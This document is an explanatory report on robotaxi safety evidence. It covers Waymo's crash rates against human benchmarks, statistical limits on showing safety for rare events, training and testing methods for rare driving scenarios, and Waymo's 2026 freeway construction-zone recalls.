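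Waymo's later mileage therefore doesn't refute RAND's argument. Human drivers in Phoenix have roughly two injury crashes per million miles, so they would average about 0.14 in 74,000 miles. A perfect record over that distance would have been almost no evidence of safety. Waymo had to rely on other evidence, such as supervised driving, simulation and engineering analysis, when it decided to let the public ride. Passengers and everyone else on the road bore whatever risk remained while Waymo accumulated the statistics.

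### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its Safety Impact data hub compares its crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
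|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo had about 3 of the most serious crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts include every qualifying crash in which another road user or object touched a moving or stopped Waymo, whoever was at fault.

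To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate, keep only passenger vehicles, remove freeways, and divide by the miles that people drove on the remaining roads. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a robotaxi fleet's record is naturally a count of its own vehicles that crashed. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would therefore make the robotaxis look about twice as bad.

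The researchers then correct for crashes that drivers never report. American safety officials estimate that police miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, but it doesn't adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Without the correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

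The last adjustment is for location. Crashes are more frequent on dense city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so the researchers weight each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The adjustment makes a large difference in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

The comparison omits some of the harm that a badly stopped car can cause. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car was not cleared for freeways, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an SUV pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing hit the Waymo. Police records leave out vehicles that weren't hit,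 so Waymo leaves out such crashes too, which keeps the comparison fair.

### What other researchers found

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises the two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers that established the method. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

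Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Even against newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

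Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, they reduced the companies' count instead of raising the human one. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, across all companies, clearly or possibly met that standard. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

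Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below human drivers' rate for all police-reportable crashes and 81% below it for injury crashes. The reduction for all police-reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 3% higher.

The two approaches use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used a human benchmark of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the figure on Waymo's hub. They averaged over the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. Their figures give Waymo a 76% reduction in injury crashes there, while the hub gives 90%. Waymo's crash rate is much lower than the human rate under both benchmarks, but the percentage depends heavily on which one is used.

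Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang estimated that, among the more serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the 28% to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Occupancy can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, though, because its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

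The operators write the crash descriptions, which is a harder problem to correct. Jang used a language model to decide from each description which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes the recorded damage showed that the driverless vehicle struck the other, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Teoh's team read the descriptions themselves and required two of the three researchers to agree, but they still relied on the operators' accounts.

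Even so, the pattern of who hits whom is consistent. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, although the sample was too small to rule out equal rates. This bears on the concern that robotaxis invite such crashes by braking too cautiously. Rear-end crashes are still among the types where Waymo's advantage is smallest, and its hub lists 88 with injuries, against a benchmark of 169.

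None of these studies compares Waymo with a careful, sober driver. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo says a crash rate for unimpaired drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Deaths so far

Waymo's vehicles had been involved in three fatal collisions by 28 August 2026 (Metzger, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, 2026), and Waymo was not judged at fault in any of them. In January 2025, a multi-car crash in San Francisco ended when a vehicle hit a Waymo from behind (NBC Bay Area). That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle (Understanding AI, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*).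 In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian, who then hit a Waymo that was slowing down in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

Two of these happened within the 271.3 million miles on Waymo's hub. At RAND's national rate, human driving would lead to about three deaths over that distance on average. A driver with that same rate would have two or fewer about 43% of the time, so on this benchmark the record is almost no evidence of whether Waymo is safer than the average human driver.

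A local benchmark is more favourable to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the cities and years they studied, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That rate is twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars adds two vehicles to the count. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over all of Waymo's miles. Two or fewer would happen by chance about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

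With two fatal crashes, a fleet would need about 286 million miles to meet that standard, and Waymo was close to that total in June. With three, it would need about 352 million. The Dallas crash happened outside the five cities on the hub, so whether it counts depends on which cities the analyst includes, and with so few fatal crashes that choice can change the answer.

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of deaths alone, and reports them together with serious injuries. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) is more sceptical of the record as a whole. This scepticism seems justified for deaths but too strong for injuries, where several methods with different weaknesses all show large reductions.

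It is still unclear whether fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. Waymo argues that they do, since its cars don't speed and have no drunk or distracted drivers. It also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, but software could fail in ways that people don't.

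### What an average leaves out

A dangerous driving habit doesn't appear in crash statistics until it causes a crash. Suppose robotaxis illegally pass stopped school buses 1,000 times, and a child steps out in front of the car in one pass out of 5,000. There is an 82% chance that no crash is recorded. Regulators and developers can still find the problem by counting the illegal passes, which are much more common than the crashes.

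An average also applies only to the places where the data was collected. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure does not reflect the problems that led Waymo to suspend its freeway service in November 2026, mentioned in CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

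In a new city, 2 million miles would probably be enough to show that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, without another 270 million. If the city's human drivers have the average benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, they would average about 7.5 over that distance. A Waymo fleet performing as it does elsewhere would average 1.3 and have an 85% chance of recording two or fewer, which is few enough to show the difference. But Waymo can only collect those miles by operating in the city, and they would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

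The effect of a software update is harder to see, because the hub combines all versions. If a faulty update doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate for a month, over 17 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from about 82% to about 81%. Federal crash reports identify the software. The copy of the Tempe report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), for example, lists the fifth generation of Waymo's system, version 10. Outsiders can therefore sort crashes by version, but they can't calculate each version's crash rate, because Waymo publishes mileage by place, not by version. If it published mileage by version, a sharp rise in injuries should show up within weeks, since the fleet drives 4 million miles a week.

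Adding cars wouldn't help show that failures affecting the whole fleet at once are rare. The formula treats each mile as a separate trial, but a bad update, a large power cut, a storm or Halloween costumes could affect thousands of cars in one evening. Evidence about such events depends on how many years and updates the fleet has been through. If a fleet-wide failure happens once every ten years on average, a company has a 61% chance of getting through five years without one. Showing with 95% confidence that such failures are rarer than once every ten years would take 30 years without one, whether the company runs 100 cars or 100,000.

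## Training and testing on rare situations made on purpose

Waiting for rare events to happen on the road is slow, so developers search old recordings for them or create them in simulation, then use them to train and test the driving software. They have to do this deliberately because ordinary training gives rare events very little weight.

### The curse of rarity

Training adjusts a neural network's numbers in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, which is the direction of change averaged over a batch of examples. Most driving examples show a car following its lane, and once the network can do that, these examples no longer change its numbers in a consistent direction. An example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van would change them in a useful direction, but averaging dilutes its effect among the many uninformative examples.

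Liu and Feng (2022) call this problem the curse of rarity in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. It differs from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which is that a scene can vary in too many ways for any dataset to cover. Even a dataset that included every kind of scene would contain so few dangerous ones that it would be hard to train a model on them.

Suppose one example in a million is dangerous, and every example pushes one number in the network up or down by one unit. Ordinary examples push it at random, while dangerous ones always push it up. After *n* examples, the dangerous ones have pushed the number up by about *n*/1,000,000 units, and the ordinary ones have added random noise of about √*n* units. For the useful push to be ten times the noise, *n* must be 100 trillion. If the developer throws the ordinary examples away, 100 dangerous ones are enough, and collecting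 them would take about 100 million examples.

Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If dangerous examples make up a share *ρ* of the data, training on all the data makes the variance of the gradient (the square of its typical noise) at least 1/*ρ* times as large as training on only the dangerous examples does. Both methods give the right gradient on average, but if *ρ* is one in a million, training on all the data needs a million times as many examples.

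The proof needs two assumptions that are hard to satisfy at the same time. The effects of ordinary examples on the network must cancel out on average, which is plausible for a network that already drives well. Each ordinary example must also change the network about as much as a dangerous one, which Liu and Feng defend mainly for the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. The factor of a million is therefore better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

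Throwing away ordinary data also requires a way to recognise the data worth keeping. Near misses are worth keeping as well as crashes, because the network has to learn both what causes a crash and what avoids one. The uneventful seconds of a crash recording, before the danger arose, can be thrown away.

### How much data plain scaling would need

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye use a similar idea to make a forecast. They start from the observation that a deep network's error falls in proportion to *n*^(−*α*), where *n* is the amount of training data. They put *α* at roughly 0.05 to 0.1. At 0.1, ten times as much data removes only about a fifth of the error.

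To explain why *α* is so small, they rank driving scenarios from the most common to the rarest and suppose that the frequency of the *i*-th is proportional to *i*^(−*β*), with *β* greater than 1. The smaller *β* is, the heavier the tail. They then derive:

*α* = (*β* − 1) / 2*β*

The noise argument, though rough, gives the same formula. A kind of scenario with frequency *p* contributes a useful push of about *np*, which exceeds the noise of √*n* only if *p* is greater than 1/√*n*. The network therefore learns roughly the *n*^(1/(2*β*)) most common kinds. The kinds it hasn't learned make up a share of driving proportional to *n*^(−(*β*−1)/(2*β*)).

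In this rough version, with *β* = 1.25 and 10 billion examples, the network learns about 3,000 kinds, and the kinds it hasn't learned make up 12% of driving. With 100 billion examples, the unlearned kinds still make up 9%.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then ask how much more data it would take to cut the error ten-thousandfold, from one in 100 to one in a million. At *β* = 1.25 the exponent is 0.1, so it would take about 10^40 times as much. The other rows below apply their formula to lighter tails.

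| *β* | Exponent *α* | Data needed to cut the error 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 10^40 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 10^24 times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10^16 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 10^12 times |

The result is sensitive to *β*, so *β* needs to be measured well, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't take their value from road data. They point out that 1.25 gives an exponent in the range that deep networks show in practice. Their argument also assumes that the data contain "intrinsic uncertainty", meaning that a situation often allows several good ways to drive but the recording shows only one. Like the heavy-tail example, the rough derivation above also assumes that learning one kind of scenario doesn't help with another.

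Their company sells a remedy, but the table supports their general point even for tails much lighter than the one they chose. The exponent never exceeds 0.5, so by the formula a developer always needs at least 100 million times as much data. The figures apply only to a developer who only collects more ordinary driving data, which no serious developer does.

A related problem is that training minimises the average error. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist in the road. If a car meets one in every 10 million scenes and fails every time, fixing that failure would reduce the average error by only one part in 10 million, although anyone would regard it as urgent.

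### Searching the recordings

The most direct remedy is to search the recordings that a fleet already has. Liu and Feng mention a Tesla proposal to flag moments when the software would have driven differently from the human at the wheel. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, describe a more elaborate search through the logs of Motional, an American developer of driverless cars:

1. Software cuts the logs into 30-second clips.
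2. A general-purpose AI model that can interpret video watches the front-camera view and rates each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10. An odd object isn't enough for a high rating. Something unusual must have made the car brake, yield, stop or change lanes.
3. Human experts review every clip rated 5 or above and reject the unsuitable ones.
4. The experts mark the moment at which the car had to make a decision, and keep the ten seconds on either side.

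The result is 20,000 clips, about 105 hours of driving. The experts confirmed 82% of the clips they reviewed. This measures the filter's false alarms but not its misses, because the experts didn't review clips rated below 5. Those clips could easily include a danger approaching from the side or behind.

Mining driving data can also find only situations the fleet has already met, perhaps just a few times. The network may then be shown the same few clips over and over. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, note that this kind of oversampling can make a model overfit, which means it learns the particular examples instead of what they have in common.

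### Oversampling a danger and still getting the right rate

Testers can make dangerous events common in a simulator, but then the crash rate they measure is far too high. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, corrects for this.

Suppose an oncoming driver turns across the car's path once in a million trips, and the car crashes in one of every five such cases. The true crash rate is then 2 in 10 million trips, so an ordinary simulation would need about 500 million trips to record 100 crashes.

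Testers instead make the oncoming driver turn across in half of all simulated trips. In 1,000 trips, about 500 include the turn and about 100 end in a crash. The testers then weight each crash by the probability of the turn in real traffic divided by its probability in the test, or 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. Adding the 100 weights and dividing by 1,000 trips gives an estimated crash rate of 0.0000002 per trip, or 2 in 10 million. If the turn happened only as often as in real traffic, it would take about 500 million trips to produce 100 crashes.

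Oversampling a danger reduces the number of trips needed to measure that danger, but not others. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry once in 10 million trips and always makes the car crash. The true crash rate rises from 2 to 3 in 10 million, but a test of 1,000 trips will almost certainly not include a mattress, so the estimate stays at 2 in 10 million. If a test did include one, which is extremely unlikely, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and the estimate would jump to about 2 in 1,000. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors balance out over an enormous number of tests, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one.

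In realistic traffic, each vehicle makes a choice at every moment, and the weight of a trip is the product of the ratios for all the choices that the testers altered. If they alter many, the weights vary too much for the estimate to be useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, deal with this by altering one vehicle at a time. At each moment, for each nearby driver, their simulator estimates the probability of each possible manoeuvre, multiplies it by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, and adds up the results. It then makes the driver with the highest total more likely to do something dangerous. Everyone else drives normally, and if nobody poses a threat, the simulator changes nothing.

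### Dense reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. The curse of rarity is severe here because almost every simulated drive ends without incident. In 2023, Shuo Feng, who co-wrote the curse-of-rarity paper, and his colleagues published a remedy in *Nature* called dense reinforcement learning. It removes the uneventful data and learns from the dangerous data that remains. They used it to test a self-driving car, with software that controlled the surrounding traffic and learned to create dangerous situations for the car.

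Bai and colleagues used the method to predict danger in data with more than 10,000 safe samples for every dangerous one. Their software discarded the obviously safe samples, trained a classifier on the harder ones, and then adjusted the classifier's last layers using only the runs in which the dangerous event occurred. The classifier predicted danger better than older methods, but it was tested on a simulated moon lander and a simulated two-legged walker, so the study doesn't show how well the approach works in traffic.

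### Generating scenes around a known failure

Developers generate scenes when they run out of recordings. Mobileye runs a scene generator in a loop with the AI agent that it uses to name classes of failure. An AI model first describes each clip from millions of hours of driving in about 120 words and rates it for features such as rarity and visibility, so that the agent can search the archive by meaning. The agent accepts a class of failure only if the driving model does markedly worse on the cases its searches find than on average. Those cases then become training data.

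Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Genario, a generator used when real examples of a failure are scarce. It rebuilds the failure as a synthetic video scene and varies it. For example, debris that the car missed might reappear in other shapes and positions, at night, in snow or in glare.

Mathematically, the loop replaces the usual training goal with a different one:

minimise over *θ* the maximum over *s* of the average error on *G*(*s*)

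Here *θ* is the driving model's set of numbers, *s* is a named scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and *G*(*s*) is a collection of real and generated variations on it. The maximum selects the scenario the model handles worst, so rarity no longer reduces the weight of the fallen motorcyclist. Averaging within each scenario protects against bad data. Boosting, an older technique, concentrates on the individual examples a model gets wrong, so a single mislabelled one can derail it.

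### The objection that nobody can generate the unforeseen

A generator can produce only what its makers think of or what its data contain. The mattress was missing from the importance-sampling example because nobody had put it there, and training has the same problem. A developer who had never heard of a kangaroo misleading a car's distance estimate would have no reason to simulate one. Generated scenes may also differ from reality in ways that affect a neural network but not a person watching the video. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a review of software that simulates how traffic scenes unfold, Zeng and Dong (2026) warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving.

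Mobileye replies that real driving reveals the failures, so the generator only has to supply the thousands of variations needed to fix each one.

The reply is a good one for repairing failures, but somebody still has to meet each kind of failure once, preferably in a test car with a supervisor at the wheel. Mobileye's tool also sets aside failures that don't recur, which the company calls "black swan" events. If those make up much of the risk from rare situations, separating discovery from repair leaves much of that risk in place. Discovering a failure also doesn't guarantee a repair, as Waymo's trouble with school buses after retraining suggests.

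### Do generated scenes work as well as real ones?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated scenes can replace real ones in training in *OpenLongTail*. Ordinary dashcams film many rare events, but they face only forwards, while driving models expect several cameras. OpenLongTail works out the car's path from the video and generates the missing side and rear views. The researchers used it to train Alpamayo-R1, an existing driving model, and then ran the model in a closed-loop simulator, where each action changes what the cameras see next.

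| Extra training | Collision rate | Driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen clips | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| Real multi-camera clips of rare events | 0.0% | 0.764 |
| Rare events with generated side views | 0.0% | 0.748 |
| Generated views, with clips from a Waymo dataset added | 5.6% | 0.748 |

Generated views did nearly as well as real ones, but the largest improvement, from 58.8% to 11.1%, came from randomly chosen clips. Some of that improvement may reflect the model getting used to the test's cameras. A model can fail in rare scenes for reasons that have little to do with rarity.

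The sample also looks small. Liu and colleagues report 53 test events with two runs each, but the percentages fit about 18 events, since 11.1% is 2 in 18 and 5.6% is 1 in 18. A model with a true crash rate of 15% on such events would get through 18 of them without a crash about one time in twenty. The experiment therefore can't show that rare-event clips, real or generated, lead to fewer collisions than random ones.

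The Waymo clips made the model worse at complex intersections, where its collision rate rose from zero to 12.5%, probably one event in eight. The team attributes this to differences between the events in the two sources. The original rare-event data had 671 clips in which cones, closures or faint markings changed the usual path and 62 in which a person directed traffic. The Waymo clips included 52 of the first kind and none of the second.

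OpenLongTail gives some evidence on the objection about realism, but almost none about coverage. The front view in every training clip was real footage, so the software didn't have to generate any rare event. OpenLongTail also makes rare events easier to discover, because anyone's dashcam can now supply the first example. The test events fell into the same broad types as the training clips, such as work zones and unusual vehicles, so the experiment didn't test how the model would handle a type that nobody had filmed.

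### Training on mined clips

The nuReasoning benchmark comes closer to testing coverage. Huang and colleagues gave driving models clips of real driving and asked them to plan a path for the next five seconds. They scored each path from 0 to 100, with the heaviest penalties for collisions and leaving the road. They also rewarded progress, comfort and similarity to what the human driver did.

A model trained on mined clips scored 64.98. The same model scored 52.63 when trained on NAVSIM, a planning dataset that isn't built around rare events. The two datasets also differ in their sensors, so the gap may not come only from the kinds of scene they contain. Still, the result fits the objection's premise that a model best handles the kinds of scene it was trained on.

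Adding three kinds of written explanation to the training data also raised the score from 64.98 to 73.09, although the model produced no explanations while driving. AI models wrote notes on where things were, why the driver acted as they did and what would have happened if they had acted differently, and people checked and corrected the last two kinds. A model that learns why a driver stopped may be able to apply the reason to a scene that looks different, which would make each discovered failure more useful for training.

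When the researchers limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, the score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. They caution that the limit also reduced the total amount of data, so the loss of variety may not fully explain the drop.

All the test clips came from the same search of the same company's logs, so a type of event that the search misses is probably missing from both training and test. The test was also open-loop, meaning the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements whatever the model did, so it couldn't show whether a small early mistake would have grown into a crash.

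### Failures that ordinary scores miss

Finding failures in rare situations requires a way to detect them. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how often the usual scores miss them. Its method, FluidTest, uses 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. People compare the path a planning model proposes with the path the human driver took, and judge whether the model's path adds a danger. AI agents then sort each danger into one of 32 types drawn from California's driver handbook, and people settle the cases the agents can't.

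The model Poutine added a danger in 65% of scenes, and the model RAP did so in 51%. The standard distance measure ranks them in the wrong order, because Poutine's paths were closer to the human ones on average (2.44 metres away, against 2.62 for RAP). An existing score based on human ratings was little better, as 40% of the paths in its top band still added a danger. In one example with a perfect rating, the model didn't give way to a cyclist, although the human driver did.

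The reviewers were told to mark any plausible future risk, so these figures aren't crash rates. Three trained reviewers agreed on about 79% of scenes. But the results weaken the reply to the main objection, because a search for failures that relies on collisions or distance would miss many of these paths. FluidTest has a similar limit, and Sun and colleagues say their list of 32 dangers isn't exhaustive.

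They also argue that their method finds scenes that are hard for every model, since Poutine added a danger in 73% of the scenes where RAP did. But reviewers marked Poutine as dangerous in about half of all scenes, so an overlap of about 50% would be expected by chance. The study therefore gives only modest support to the idea that some scenes are edge cases for every system.

### A driving test in two parts

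In October 2026, the Michigan-led team behind the one-vehicle-at-a-time method proposed a test that independent examiners could give to any automated driving system without seeing its code. Liu and colleagues start from the observation that software can fail in routine driving too, and cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Some of those crashes may still have involved edge cases, since ordinary-looking scenes can be edge cases too.

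The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For that skill, the researchers took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and described each by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, left out cases that were trivially easy or physically impossible, and sampled the hard ones most densely. The car drives each case three times, and a single collision fails the skill.

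*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that researchers use widely, passed the test for 6 of the 14 skills in simulation.

| Skill | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
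| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

A pass rests on the assumption that a car that handles one case will also handle similar ones. The researchers' own findings cast doubt on this. In the second part of the test, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout when another car edged in, but only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. A sample of cases could easily have left out those positions.

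That second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in continuous simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to make other drivers' mistakes more frequent. Over about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, compared with one per 330,000 miles for the average human driver. The researchers also found problems they hadn't set out to find, including the roundabout fault, which Autoware's developers fixed. The car failed to slow for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. It also stopped for a car that it wrongly expected to run a red light, a weakness already listed in Autoware's manual.

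This is the best evidence in these experiments that a simulator can be used to find failures as well as help fix them. The examiners only had to imagine careless drivers, and the interaction with those drivers produced a failure they didn't have to think of in advance, a car stuck in a roundabout.

A test can easily fail a system a thousand times worse than a human driver, so the result doesn't show whether this test could tell a good robotaxi from a slightly unsafe one. On a real test track, a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases, which covered two skills, but a car that failed one such case in five would pass all ten about 11% of the time. The simulated town's human crash rate is 2.93 per million miles, close to Michigan's 3.00, but this is weaker evidence of realism than it appears because the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' error rates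 to reproduce real crash statistics.

The largest gap is in perception, because the researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every object instead of making it interpret camera and lidar data. A pedestrian's unfamiliar yellow raincoat therefore could not have caused a failure. The researchers say future versions could simulate the sensors too. The dangers in the traffic simulation come from other drivers' mistakes, so it also leaves out dangers from changes to the road, such as a work crew closing a lane.

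## Closed freeway lanes: an edge case that came back

Waymo stopped driverless trips on American freeways in November 2026 because of closed lanes, which that simulation left out. It had known about the problem since April and released a fix in June, but its cars drove into closed lanes again in the autumn.

Much of the evidence comes from recall notices. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, a US recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, and the maker must file one even if it has already fixed the fault. Waymo files its notices with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software remotely, so the cars don't go to a garage for a recall.

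### The spring failures and the June recall

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. Employees, journalists and other guests had already been riding on freeways for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, and Waymo had tested the cars on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads.

Waymo described the first failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Road crews had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to help its cars recognise and respond to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next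 day.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of its fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall report dated 12 June, but the filing itself is dated 17 June. The earlier date fits the text better, because Waymo wrote in the filing that the remedy was still to come, and it began installing the new software on 16 June.

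Reports also differ on when the cars returned. In its amended report to NHTSA, dated 2 July, Waymo said it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* dates the return to late July, starting in Phoenix. The cars probably drove on freeways for about a month before Waymo offered those routes to the public again.

### Why a car would drive between two cones

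Waymo told NHTSA that the cause could be the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Recognising the zone is harder than recognising the cones. The space between two cones on a freeway is often empty and wide enough to drive through, so a self-driving car has to infer from the whole row that the lane is closed. Similarly, the right response to a stop sign can depend on whether a worker is holding the pole.

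The invented numbers in this table illustrate the priority problem. Suppose the planning software adds up penalties for each possible path and picks the path with the lowest total. The closed lane is empty, so its penalty for collision risk is only 2, but the software adds another penalty for entering it.

| Situation | Penalty for staying in the open lane | Penalty for driving between the cones | Choice |
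|---|---|---|---|
| Open lane clear; closed-lane penalty of 5 | 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Stay |
| Lorries merging into the open lane; closed-lane penalty of 5 | 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Enter |
| Lorries merging; closed-lane penalty of 50 | 8 | 2 + 50 = 52 | Stay |
| Lorries merging; penalty of 50, but the software is only 10% sure the lane is closed | 8 | 2 + 10% of 50 = 7 | Enter |

A large enough penalty would always keep the car out of a closed lane, but driving through the cones is sometimes right, for example to escape a lorry that can't stop. Engineers therefore have to improve both how the car recognizes closures and how it sets its priorities. Waymo's June update aimed to do both, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

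Philip Koopman connects the failures to Waymo's move to end-to-end learning. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he told The Verge that details such as a gap between two cones have caused problems for Waymo's cars since then. Nobody sets the penalties by hand in a learned system, so an engineer can't simply change a 5 to a 50. Ghosh and colleagues' results partly support him, since purely learned planners did worse in their simulated work zones than planners with written rules. But a badly chosen weight in a hand-written planner could cause the same failure, and Waymo's stated causes don't distinguish between the two explanations.

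### Eleven more incidents

The cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Clubic adds that the last three happened three days after Waymo tried to reduce this risk by changing where its cars could drive.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless-car permits, cited two incidents. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, gave their dates in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. If these dates are right, the Burlingame cars belong to the first eight incidents and are separate from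 the three on 9 November.

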